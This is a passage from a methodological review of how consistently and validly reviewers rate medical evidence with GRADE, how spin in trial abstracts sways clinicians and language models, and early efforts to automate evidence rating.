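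Mustafa and colleagues' 0.72 almost certainly describes the average of two people's ratings, while Hartling and colleagues' 0.44 describes agreement between two individuals, so the difference between these figures doesn't show that the first group of raters agreed far more.

The evidence for this is that Mustafa and colleagues' coefficients rise with the number of raters. They report 0.80 for three students and 0.84 for four, and 0.74 and 0.79 for the same numbers of Working Group members. Adding people to a study doesn't make any two of them agree more. It does make their average more stable, because individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula describes how much:

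$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of one rater and $r_k$ is that of the average of $k$ raters. Setting $k = 2$ and solving for $r_1$ gives $r_1 = r_2/(2 - r_2)$, so a two-rater reliability of 0.66 for students implies 0.49 for a single student, and 0.72 for Working Group members implies 0.56 for a single member. For ratings by impression, the single-rater values are only about 0.18 and 0.16.

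The formula also predicts the coefficients for three and four raters. It gives 0.74 and 0.80 from the students' 0.66, and 0.79 and 0.84 from the Working Group's 0.72. Each group's predictions match the other group's published coefficients to within 0.01, so the paper's abstract may have swapped the two groups' results for three and four raters.

Even the single-rater values aren't comparable with an unweighted kappa. Xie and Machado's *Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation (GRADE)* (2021) describes Mustafa and colleagues' statistic as an intraclass correlation. Like a weighted kappa, an intraclass correlation counts near misses as partial agreement, while an unweighted kappa counts them as complete disagreement.

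The same ratings can produce different figures for agreement or reliability, depending on the statistic. Suppose two reviewers rate 100 bodies of evidence, and each uses each of the four levels 25 times. They agree on 60 and differ by one level on the other 40. The unweighted kappa is 0.47. A weighted kappa that penalises disagreements in proportion to their distance is 0.68, and one that uses the square of the distance, which behaves much like an intraclass correlation, is 0.84. The reliability of the two reviewers' average rating is 0.91.

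Xie and Machado note that the first version of GRADE had a kappa of 0.40 and suggest that more detailed guidance has since improved agreement. That may be true, but the rise from 0.40 to 0.66 or 0.72 doesn't show it, because part of the rise comes from using a different statistic.

### Newer studies

In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) tested GRADE on harder material, network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. If trials have tested drugs A and B only against placebo, the analysis uses those trials to estimate how A compares with B. Three or four of the study's thirteen assessors rated each of four networks.

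| Outcome | Agreement with GRADE | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure response | 0.49 | 160 minutes |
| Weight loss | 0.55 | 290 minutes |
| Change in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms | 0.61 | 316 minutes |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.70 | 481 minutes |

The agreement figures are values of Gwet's AC, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and is less sensitive to ratings that bunch in one category. For the two reviewers in the earlier example, who sorted 100 bodies of evidence into two groups, kappa was 0.38 but Gwet's AC is 0.71, because it attributes less of their agreement to chance. Minozzi and colleagues also gave partial credit for near misses, so their values of 0.49 to 0.70 may correspond to considerably lower unweighted kappas. The estimates are also rough because there were so few assessors. The interval for seizure response, for example, runs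 from 0.23 to 0.76.

In Minozzi, Cinquini and Del Giovane's 2024 presentation, *Comparison between CINeMA and GRADE to assess the certainty of evidence*, the assessors received ready-made ratings for risk of bias and indirectness, along with a threshold for an important effect. In practice reviewers have to produce these themselves, and they often disagree. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (2020), Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues had four raters apply this standard tool to the primary outcomes of randomised trials and found low agreement. GRADE assessments made from scratch would probably vary more than those in the table.

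The assessors also used CINeMA, a method in which software applies many of the rules. Their agreement when using it was between 0.61 and 0.73 on three of the networks but only 0.02 on the stroke network, the most complex one, so automating some of the steps didn't guarantee consistent ratings. *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA* (Battain, Lamiani and colleagues, 2026) asked the same 13 people about their experience. The assessors described GRADE as clear and transparent but slow and open to subjectivity. They found imprecision conceptually difficult, as Hartling and colleagues had.

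Training seems to help raters agree. In Brazil, 65 researchers enrolled in an eight-week online GRADE course, and the 48 who finished it rated two reviews before the course and two afterwards. Dorneles, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of an online course on agreement rates*, found that after the course the raters agreed more with each other and with a standard answer, and about 78% of them rated the overall certainty as low or very low. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from differences between the reviews.

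A more structured procedure can also raise agreement without bringing ratings closer to an expert's. In *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015) gave two researchers a checklist and used a statistical model to convert their answers into a rating. The two researchers' weighted kappa was 0.79. But when a researcher with no GRADE experience used the checklist on 15 other reviews, agreement with an experienced member of the GRADE Working Group was only 0.11, rising to 0.35 after the model was adjusted. The sample was too small for a precise figure. When the checklist and the expert differed, the checklist usually produced the lower rating, partly because it added up small flaws that the expert had considered too minor to count.

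*A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* (Kamso, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. Two raters each confirmed or changed a rating that software had generated from fixed rules. Across 374 comparisons, their agreement was between 0.96 and 1.00. But both raters started from the same suggestion, and 292 of the comparisons had only one study, so there was no variation between studies to judge. The result shows that reviewers seldom overrule a reasonable suggestion, and they might have agreed much less without one.

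### Do ratings predict later results?

Even perfectly consistent ratings would be of little use if they were unrelated to how trustworthy an estimate is. Researchers can't observe a treatment's true effect, but they can check whether highly rated estimates change less as new trials appear.

For *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans and colleagues (2015) took 37 Cochrane reports with outcomes that had reached high certainty and arranged the studies by date. They then prepared 160 documents, each containing only part of the evidence, so that some resembled what a reviewer would have seen years earlier. Professional reviewers rated each document in duplicate using the US version of GRADE, and their agreement was 0.56. Gartlehner and colleagues then checked whether the estimate stayed stable as later studies were added.

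The ratings separated stable from unstable estimates only slightly better than guessing. The concordance index was between 0.56 and 0.58 for three definitions of "stable", where 0.5 is guessing, as with AUROC.

The ratings were also poorly calibrated. In a survey, 208 experts expected at least 86% of high-certainty estimates to remain stable, but only 71% to 76% did. They expected at most 33% of estimates with the lowest rating to remain stable, but 54% did under the strictest definition of stability. Moderate ratings matched expectations well. Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that many of the low and very low ratings were too strict.

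The choice of reports may have contributed to that conclusion. Every outcome in the sample had eventually reached high certainty, which usually requires later trials to agree with earlier ones. The sample therefore probably excluded many outcomes whose promising early results did not hold up, the cases where a low rating would have been a useful warning. Noise in the ratings also weakens any prediction based on them, so an ideal rater might have done better than 0.58.

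An estimate can also be stable without being close to the truth. Older GRADE definitions, such as those in *Physical activity, diet and other behavioural interventions for improving cognition*, called evidence high quality when further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. The current definitions concern how close the estimate is to the true effect, so a low rating can be right even if the estimate never moves. For example, ten more trials of a drug's effect on bone density might confirm the earlier result exactly and still leave doctors unsure whether the drug prevents fractures.

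In *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) compared 207 pairs of original and updated Cochrane reviews. They report that low or very low ratings had 2.1 times the odds of changing category compared with moderate or high ones. No moderate or high rating fell to very low, while 9 of 39 very low ratings rose to moderate or high.

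The test behind the figure of about 2.1 compares the number of upgrades with the number of downgrades. Among the 192 pairs with usable effect sizes, 33 moved up from low to moderate or better, and 16 moved down across the same line. The ratio is a fair comparison of how often lower-rated and higher-rated reviews changed only if the two groups started with similar numbers of reviews.

Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2020) found a different pattern over an overlapping period. In *The quality of evidence for medical interventions does not improve or worsen*, they examined 151 updated Cochrane reviews, and the rating stayed the same in 103, fell in 28 and rose in 20. They counted any change of level, not just changes across the line between low and moderate. In both studies, some changes may come from reviewers judging much the same evidence differently, given how often reviewers disagree.

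More troubling, Djulbegovic and colleagues found that effect sizes barely changed on average, whether a review's rating had risen or fallen. They divided the odds ratio in one version of each review by the odds ratio in the other, so that a value of 1 would mean no change. The average was 1.02 in both groups. They concluded that GRADE doesn't reliably distinguish accurate estimates from biased ones and that methods for appraising evidence urgently need refinement.

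That conclusion goes further than the data allow, because certainty concerns how large the error could be, not its direction. Suppose the true odds ratio for two treatments is 0.80, and low-certainty evidence gives estimates of 0.50 and 1.28. Both are badly wrong, but their errors cancel, and the geometric mean of their ratios to the true value is exactly 1. Some flaws tend to exaggerate benefits. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite earlier research in which trials without double-blinding overstated effects by 13% on average. But imprecision can push an estimate either way, and GRADE combines it with risk of bias in one rating, which can hide the exaggeration.

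Djulbegovic and colleagues also measured how far estimates moved regardless of direction. The median change in the odds ratio was 12% for upgraded reviews, 21% for downgraded ones and 13% for those that stayed in the same category. These figures don't settle whether low-certainty estimates move further, because the upgraded and downgraded groups both compare a low-certainty version with a higher-certainty one. A more direct test would divide all the reviews by their original rating and compare how far their estimates moved.

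There were also few changes. Only 16 reviews were downgraded, and the interval around their average ratio ran from 0.44 to 2.37, so the study could easily have missed a large difference between the groups. In 71 cases the update added only one trial, which often isn't enough to change a pooled estimate much, but Djulbegovic and colleagues got similar results when they separately analyzed updates with more new trials.

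Most of the reviews also covered only randomised trials, so the study provides little information on how well GRADE separates randomised from observational evidence, where it may do better. Observational studies once suggested that hormone replacement therapy cut heart attacks by 40% to 50%, and doctors advised millions of women to take it. A large randomised trial later found no such protection. Under GRADE, the observational evidence would normally have started at low certainty.

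Together, these studies provide weak support for the ratings as predictions. The results are consistent with ratings that carry some information about the likely error, but they don't show that a four-level rating measures that error accurately.

### What this means for testing models

A model that always gave the ideal rating would still disagree with an answer key that contains mistakes. Suppose each body of evidence has one best rating, and a typical reviewer gives it 75% of the time and is otherwise one level too high or too low, with equal probability. Two such reviewers would agree in about 59% of cases (0.75² + 0.25² × 0.5). The ideal model would match each reviewer in 75% of cases.

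These invented numbers aren't far from the real ones. If ratings are spread across the four levels as in Howick and colleagues' updated reviews, a kappa of 0.44 corresponds to raw agreement of about 60%. A model that matched 60% of published ratings could therefore be about as consistent with reviewers as they are with each other. A model could also score higher than that, because when two reviewers are compared, both make mistakes.

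For ratings treated as numbers, a standard formula gives the limit:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{model}}\,\rho_{\text{key}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that would remain without random error, and the two values of $\rho$ are the reliabilities of the model and the answer key. If the model is perfect and the key comes from single raters with reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.56, the highest expected correlation is 0.70 to 0.75. Averaging two raters raises the key's reliability to 0.66 to 0.72 and the highest expected correlation to 0.81 to 0.85.

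A model can exceed this limit if its errors resemble the reviewers' errors. It might have learned to treat a high I² as serious inconsistency, as many reviewers do, and so match their ratings even where they were wrong. It might also have memorised the published review. An unusually high score is a reason to check for shared errors and memorisation.

Random errors do less harm in training data than in a test, because they tend to average out over thousands of training examples. A model trained on inconsistent ratings could become more consistent than the raters, but its score on a test with one rating per case would barely reflect that.

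Researchers could get a better answer key by having several people rate each case independently. If one rater's reliability is 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that they would need four raters to reach 0.8 and nine to reach 0.9. But at the speeds that Minozzi and colleagues recorded, four raters would spend between 11 and 32 hours on a single network.

Scoring a model against a better answer key would still only measure its agreement with human judgement. To test whether its ratings are valid, researchers could give it the early trials of a treatment and check whether the estimates it rates as high-certainty hold up better in later trials than those it rates lower, as Gartlehner and colleagues did with human raters. The later trials would have to be newer than the model's training data, since a model trained on them could give the right rating without assessing the early evidence.

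## Spin in trial abstracts, and how readers and models respond to it

Reviewers who rate a body of evidence work from full trial reports. Most other readers see only the abstract, and the trial's authors choose which results it includes and how to describe them. Spin is reporting, whether deliberate or careless, that makes a treatment look better than the study's results support. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, count unintentional distortion as spin, so a rater who finds it isn't accusing anyone of lying.

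Language models may also have access only to an abstract, because many full articles are behind paywalls. A model that repeats the abstract's conclusion can overstate a treatment's benefit before anyone has rated the evidence.

### The main kinds of spin

Most research on spin concerns trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant. This usually means that the 95% confidence interval includes the value for no difference between the treatments, or equivalently that the p-value is above 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments had the same effect.) Such a trial hasn't shown a benefit, so a rater can check fairly easily whether the abstract implies that it has.

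*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) classified the spin in 93 trials of this kind. In the results sections of the abstracts, authors most often drew attention to a significant secondary outcome (13 abstracts) or to a subgroup in whom the treatment seemed to work (10). Even if a treatment does nothing, 20 independent tests of it have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one significant result. In eight abstracts, authors emphasised that patients in one group had improved since the start of the trial, but patients often improve without treatment, which is why trials have a comparison group.

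The conclusions of 17 abstracts covered only how effective the treatment was, and nine presented a non-significant difference as proof that the two treatments were equally good. A trial can support that claim only if its confidence interval excludes every difference large enough to matter.

Spin takes other forms in studies without randomisation. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on the subject. In one of those reports, 53% of 128 abstracts of non-randomised studies used causal language, such as "X increases Y", that the study design couldn't justify. In a sample of observational studies, 56% of the papers included a recommendation for clinical practice, and 86% of those didn't mention the need for a randomised trial first.

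### One abstract before and after correction

In 2002, Osborne and colleagues published a trial comparing the drugs fulvestrant and anastrozole in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints the abstract next to a version that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. Both versions call the drugs "treatment A" and "comparator B". The hazard ratio is the rate at which cancers progressed on A divided by the rate on B, so a value below 1 favours A.

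| | Original abstract | Corrected abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the cancer progressed (primary outcome) | A "as effective as" B; hazard ratio 0.92 (0.74 to 1.14) | A "not more effective than" B; same figures |
| Time until treatment failed | Absent | No significant difference; hazard ratio 0.96 (0.77 to 1.19) |
| Deaths | Absent | 35.4% on A, 33.5% on B |
| Response to treatment, or stable disease for 24 weeks | 42.2% on A, 36.1% on B | Absent |
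| Duration of response | Significantly longer on A; medians of 19.0 and 10.8 months | Significantly longer on A; no medians |
| Conclusion | A at least as effective, slightly better on some measures, and a further option for patients | A not more effective |

The trial did not show that the drugs were equally effective, since its interval runs from cancers progressing 26% more slowly on A to 14% faster. "Not more effective" is also too strong, because a 26% reduction would be a real advantage. Under GRADE, a reviewer rating the claim "there is a benefit" would lower the certainty for imprecision and write that A "may" or "likely" delays progression. The original abstract overstated A's benefit and left out some outcomes. The corrected abstract is better because it includes those outcomes, but its conclusion is too certain that A has no benefit.

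### How common spin is

Chiu and colleagues found five measurements of how often spin appeared in the abstracts of randomised trials that tested whether one treatment was better and had a non-significant primary outcome. The share of abstracts with spin ranged from 40% to 68%, with a median of 60.5%. For abstracts of trials of all kinds, the range was 10% to 84%. The researchers defined spin in different ways, which probably explains some of the spread.

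Khan and colleagues found spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts of 93 trials from six leading journals, so peer review at prestigious journals doesn't remove it. The level of spin was low in 30 abstracts, whose authors had generally acknowledged the non-significant result or expressed some uncertainty. Only five abstracts had a high level of spin, with no acknowledgement, no uncertainty and no call for further trials. High levels were more common in Chiu and colleagues' review. Across the studies that measured severity, 141 of 474 abstracts (30%) had a high level of spin in their conclusions.

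Commercial motives don't explain most of this spin. Khan and colleagues found no association between spin and industry funding or the authors' conflicts of interest, and Chiu and colleagues found the evidence on funding inconclusive.

More recent counts differ by specialty. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023) found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts (78%), while *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2022), which covered five leading journals, found it in only about a third. Systematic reviews can have the same problem. In *The presence of spin is commonly found in the abstracts*, Abesteh, Abdel Khalik and colleagues (2025) found spin in the abstracts of 12 of 16 reviews of robot-assisted partial knee replacement. Six of these reviews concluded that the robotic operation was beneficial even though the underlying studies had a high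 risk of bias.

All these percentages depend on who rates the abstracts. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) reports a mean kappa of 0.56 between two reviewers who looked for spin independently. Khan and colleagues' raters agreed somewhat more, with kappas between 0.64 and 0.79 for different sections of a paper. If 40% of abstracts contain spin and two raters use the label equally often, a kappa of 0.56 means they agree on about 79% of abstracts. The raters in both studies settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have settled them differently.

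Yavchitz and colleagues also compared 70 trial reports with the press releases about them. Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 press releases for trials whose abstract conclusions contained spin, and in 7 of the other 42. For 41 of the trials, they also found a news story. Seventeen of these trials had spin in the abstract, and for 16 of them the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news story. Press officers and journalists seem to have copied most of the spin from the abstracts.

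### Effects on clinicians and patients

In 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published a randomised trial of spin. *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, the protocol on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes how they chose 30 abstracts of cancer trials. Each trial had two groups, at least 100 patients and a non-significant primary outcome, and each abstract had spin in its conclusion. Ten of the abstracts had no acknowledgement of the non-significant result in the conclusion, and the other 20 had milder spin.

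One researcher rewrote each abstract without spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length, and another checked the new version. They removed the names of authors, journals and treatments from both versions so that readers couldn't rely on what they already thought of a drug.

The readers were 300 clinicians who had published trials, run them or reviewed grant applications, so they should have been hard to mislead. Each read one abstract, chosen at random, and answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Boutron and colleagues didn't tell them that the study was about spin. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average answers:

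| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would treatment A benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 |
| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 |
| Are you interested in reading the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 |

The 95% interval for the difference in perceived benefit ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so spin probably raised the ratings, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The differences in rigour and in interest in the full article were also significant, but the other two differences weren't. The lower scores for rigour suggest that some clinicians noticed something wrong with the original abstracts.

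An effect of 0.71 is fairly small. The width of the interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.8, so spin moved the average by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a clinician who read a version with spin would give a higher rating than one who read a version without it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect. Both averages were well below the midpoint of the scale.

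Later trials help show which parts of spin mislead readers. Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care physicians to read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. Both versions reported the primary outcome clearly, and the researchers had removed subgroup results from both. The two groups' ratings of the treatment hardly differed (p = 0.69). Physicians who read the overstated conclusion also rated it about one point less valid than the other group rated theirs. An overstated conclusion doesn't seem to do much harm when the abstract clearly reports the primary outcome.

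Boutron and colleagues' trial, by contrast, rewrote the results sections as well as the conclusions. *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) also compared an original abstract with a rewritten one. Most of the physiotherapists who read the original didn't spot the spin, and as a group they were moderately more confident that the treatment worked than those who read the rewritten version.

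Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, varied the result as well as the spin. They invented a trial of two drugs for back pain, Naranex and Bulofil. Naranex always reduced disability by 1.31 points more on a 24-point scale, but some readers saw a p-value of 0.06 and others saw 0.04. The versions with spin had a favourable title, subgroup results and phrases such as "much better". The 297 people who completed the study, most of them health students in France, rated their agreement with "Naranex is better than Bulofil" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The median answers were:

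| | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.06 (interval −0.08 to 2.70) | 1 | 6 |
| p = 0.04 (interval 0.08 to 2.54) | 7 | 7 |

Spin made no visible difference to the significant result, because readers' answers were already at the top of the scale. It moved the median for the non-significant result by five points. Jankowski and colleagues point out that the versions with spin also included subgroup results, so the five-point shift doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

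The answer of 1 is also hard to justify. The estimate and nearly all of its interval favoured Naranex, so a careful reader might have answered 4 or 5. The abstract without spin stated several times that differences were not statistically significant, and its readers apparently took this to mean that Naranex was no better. Changing the p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 moved the median answer from one end of the scale to the other, although the evidence had barely changed. Neither version told readers how certain the benefit was, which is what they needed to know.

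Patients may be easier to mislead than clinicians. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) reports how patients and caregivers responded to news stories about drug research with and without spin. For stories about late-stage randomised trials, they rated the treatment's benefit 7.2 on average with spin and 4.9 without, a difference of 2.3 points. The difference was 1.8 points for early trials in people and 1.7 for studies that hadn't yet involved patients. News stories differ from abstracts in too many ways to compare these results directly with the clinicians' 0.71.

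### Effects on language models

Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts and the questions that the clinicians had answered. The models included commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ones that anyone can download, such as Llama 3, and ones with extra training on medical text. All date from 2024 or earlier.

They first tested whether the models could detect spin. In the prompt, they explained what spin is and asked for a yes or no answer about one abstract at a time. The models' average accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 and GPT-4o Mini 0.85, while the weakest models gave the same answer for every abstract. The medical models averaged 0.63, no better than the general models that anyone can download (0.64).

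These scores may overstate how well the models understood the abstracts. In both of the corrected cancer abstracts that Yun and colleagues quote at length, the conclusion is that the treatment "was not more effective than" the alternative. If the other corrected versions have similar wording, a model could tell the corrected abstracts from the originals by that wording alone, without comparing the authors' claims with their numbers.

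In the main test, each model read one version of an abstract at a time and rated the benefit of the treatment from 0 to 10. The ratings averaged 3.38 points higher with spin than without it. The gap ranged from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, and every model's gap was larger than the clinicians' 0.71. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had identified almost every case of spin when asked, but it still rated the treatments 2.50 points higher when the abstract had spin. The rating prompt hadn't mentioned spin, and the model evidently didn't use its ability to detect it.

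Yun and colleagues conclude that models are more susceptible to spin than human experts. The results fit that conclusion, but a small gap between ratings of abstracts with and without spin doesn't prove careful reading. A clinician who rates every new cancer drug 3, whatever the abstract contains, has a gap of zero. Some of the clinicians' apparent resistance may have been general scepticism about new treatments, and there is less reason to expect that from a model asked to answer from the abstract alone.

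Spin also persisted when models rewrote the abstracts for lay readers. Yun and colleagues asked each model to summarise the abstracts in language a fifth grader could understand, then had three models rate the treatments from the summaries. The table compares the resulting gaps with those from the original abstracts.

| Model that did the rating | Gap from abstracts | Gap from plain summaries |
|---|---|---|
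| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

The summaries contained almost exactly as much spin as the abstracts they were based on, much like the press releases. The gaps depended mostly on which model did the rating, and hardly at all on which one had written the summary. A separate problem is that models can overgeneralise results that the authors reported fairly.

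For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised two versions of an abstract about a leukaemia treatment. From the original, which contained spin, it wrote that the treatment improved blood counts, that overall survival hardly changed, and that girls did better than boys. From the corrected version, it wrote that the treatment wasn't better than the regular medicine. Both summaries were reasonably faithful to their abstracts, but a parent who read the first might remember the good news about girls, and subgroup results like that often turn out to be chance. No human readers rated the summaries, so their effect on parents and patients is unknown.

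### How much of the shift was warranted

A perfect reader would sometimes rate the two versions differently, because they often contain different results. The corrected breast cancer abstract also reports slightly more deaths on treatment A and no significant difference in a second outcome. These results give a reader good reason to think less of the drug.

The problem is clearer in another abstract, from a trial of a method for finding precancerous changes in the cervix. The method was used alongside colposcopy, an examination with a magnifying instrument. The original abstract reports results by subgroup. Among women with mildly abnormal screening results, doctors found precancerous changes in 14.4% with the new method and 11.4% without it. The corrected version gives the result for all the women, 21.8% against 19.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). GPT-4o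 Mini rated the benefit at 7 from the original and 3 from the corrected version.

The model apparently didn't have the overall result when it gave the 7, so part of the four-point gap reflects a difference in evidence. A careful reader would still have given less than a 7. The trial used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the hoped-for direction and halves the p-value. The reported p-value of 0.035 would have been about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test. The emphasis on a subgroup was another warning sign.

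Nobody has worked out how large the gap should be for these 30 pairs, so we can't tell how much of the 3.38 points is justified. Researchers could find out by giving models two versions of the same abstract with identical results and different wording, as Shinohara and colleagues did with physicians. The wording barely changed the physicians' ratings, and it might have as little effect on the models' ratings.

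Yun and colleagues' second experiment comes somewhat closer to this. They collected 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research in which other researchers had found spin, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one without it. GPT-4o seems to have worked from the abstracts alone, so it could tone down a claim or drop a flattering result, but it could not restore results missing from them. The average gap in perceived benefit fell to 1.99 points. Nearly all the models still rated the versions with spin higher, and their accuracy at detecting it fell to 0.60.

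The smaller gap fits the idea that missing results caused part of the original shift. The roughly two points that remained suggest that wording and emphasis also have an effect. But the difference between 3.38 and 1.99 can't be taken as the effect of missing results alone. The abstracts came from different specialties, and GPT-4o may have left some of the spin in place, which would also shrink the gap. Yun and colleagues attribute the change to a model having written the corrected versions. They had no clinicians rate these abstracts, so there is no human figure to compare with the 1.99.

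### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the rating prompt, all of which told the model to be more sceptical of an abstract if it contained spin. One version included a correct label stating whether the abstract contained spin. Another used the label the model itself had given in the detection test. The third had the model decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer. The table shows the gap in perceived benefit for five of the models and the average for all 22.

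| Model | Original prompt | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
| Average of 22 models | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

Detecting spin and rating the treatment in one answer worked best, and it is also the most practical, since users don't normally have correct labels. It reduced the gap for every model, including those that were poor at detecting spin, but 17 of the 22 models still had a larger gap than the clinicians.

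This prompt did better than a correct label, which is odd because a model's own judgement will sometimes be wrong. Yun and colleagues had hoped that answering the detection question first would lead the models to reason more critically about the results. Another explanation is that some models may have answered "yes" to nearly every abstract and then marked everything down, which would leave both versions with low ratings that are closer together. For the cervical screening abstract, GPT-4o Mini's rating fell from 7 to 4 for the original and from 3 to 2 for the corrected version.

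The size of the gap is therefore an incomplete measure of success. A model that rated every treatment 0 would have no gap and would be useless. AlpaCare's gap of −1.29 means that it rated the same trials' treatments lower when the abstract contained spin. That is an overcorrection, and averaging it with the other models' results makes the prompt look slightly better than it is. A better test would compare each rating with an expert judgement based on the full trial report. A model can also follow an instruction to be sceptical without identifying which claim went too far, so a smaller gap doesn't show that it understood the spin.

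The remedies were less effective on the 150 further abstracts. Correct labels reduced the gap from 1.99 to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it at 2.00, probably because about two in five were wrong. Detecting spin before rating helped somewhat, but less than with the cancer abstracts. A developer who adds a warning about spin to a prompt can therefore expect some improvement, but how much will depend on the model and the kind of abstract.

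### Comparing reported outcomes with planned ones

Prompting a model cannot recover results that the abstract leaves out. To detect the omission, someone has to compare the abstract with another document, such as the trial's registered plan or the methods section of the full paper. If the researchers planned to measure blood pressure but the abstract reports only cholesterol, they may have switched outcomes after seeing the data.

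Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested whether small models can do the central step, deciding whether a reported outcome matches a planned one. This takes some medical knowledge. "Glycaemic control" counts as a match for a planned measurement of HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels. "Pain" doesn't match a planned outcome of pain severity and knee movement, because it leaves out knee movement.

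They used four models with seven or eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. They took the probability that each model gave to "yes" and to "no" as its next word, instead of reading a written answer. They used 100 labelled pairs to choose how high the probability of "yes" had to be to count as a match. Three models then voted on each pair. On 2,496 test pairs, the vote reached an F1 of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.90.

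The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Only 21% of the pairs were matches, so always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time. Earlier researchers reported F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.90 with versions of BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, after training them on labelled pairs. Duplicates in their data made the task easier, but the training probably helped too.

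The models were also sensitive to small changes in the instructions. Ajdovec and colleagues reviewed the pairs that one model, OLMo, had misclassified and found that it sometimes accepted partly reported outcomes as matches. They then revised the prompt in several rounds to specify that a reported outcome should include every part of the planned one. The final wording improved two models, but Llama 3 then rejected so many pairs that it found only a third of the real matches. When the researchers asked for explanations, more than half were useful and about one in ten contained invented details.

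Although the paper appeared in October 2026, its four models are about as old as those Yun and colleagues tested, and much smaller than the best of them. Neither study shows how the far more capable models of late 2026 respond to spin. Newer models may detect a missing primary outcome without help, or they may, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identify spin almost perfectly and still give higher ratings because of it. Ajdovec and colleagues suggest testing larger models and giving them the whole trial report at once so they can look for discrepancies directly.

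## Rating a body of evidence by machine

An abstract with spin can mislead any rater who relies on it, so a careful rating needs better sources. Researchers have built systems that take in full trial reports, the data reviewers extracted from them, or the finished review, and return a certainty rating or one of the judgements behind it. Some systems learn from past ratings, others follow fixed rules, and the newer ones prompt a language model.

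### Learning from past ratings

Experienced reviewers need about half an hour to rate the evidence on one outcome. In *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tried to predict that rating from the contents of the review. They used scripts to collect 13,440 ratings from 2,252 Cochrane reviews, along with the reviewers' reasons for lowering them. They dropped cases where the deductions didn't add up to the published rating. Of the ratings they kept, 14% were high, 31% moderate, 34% low and 20% very low.

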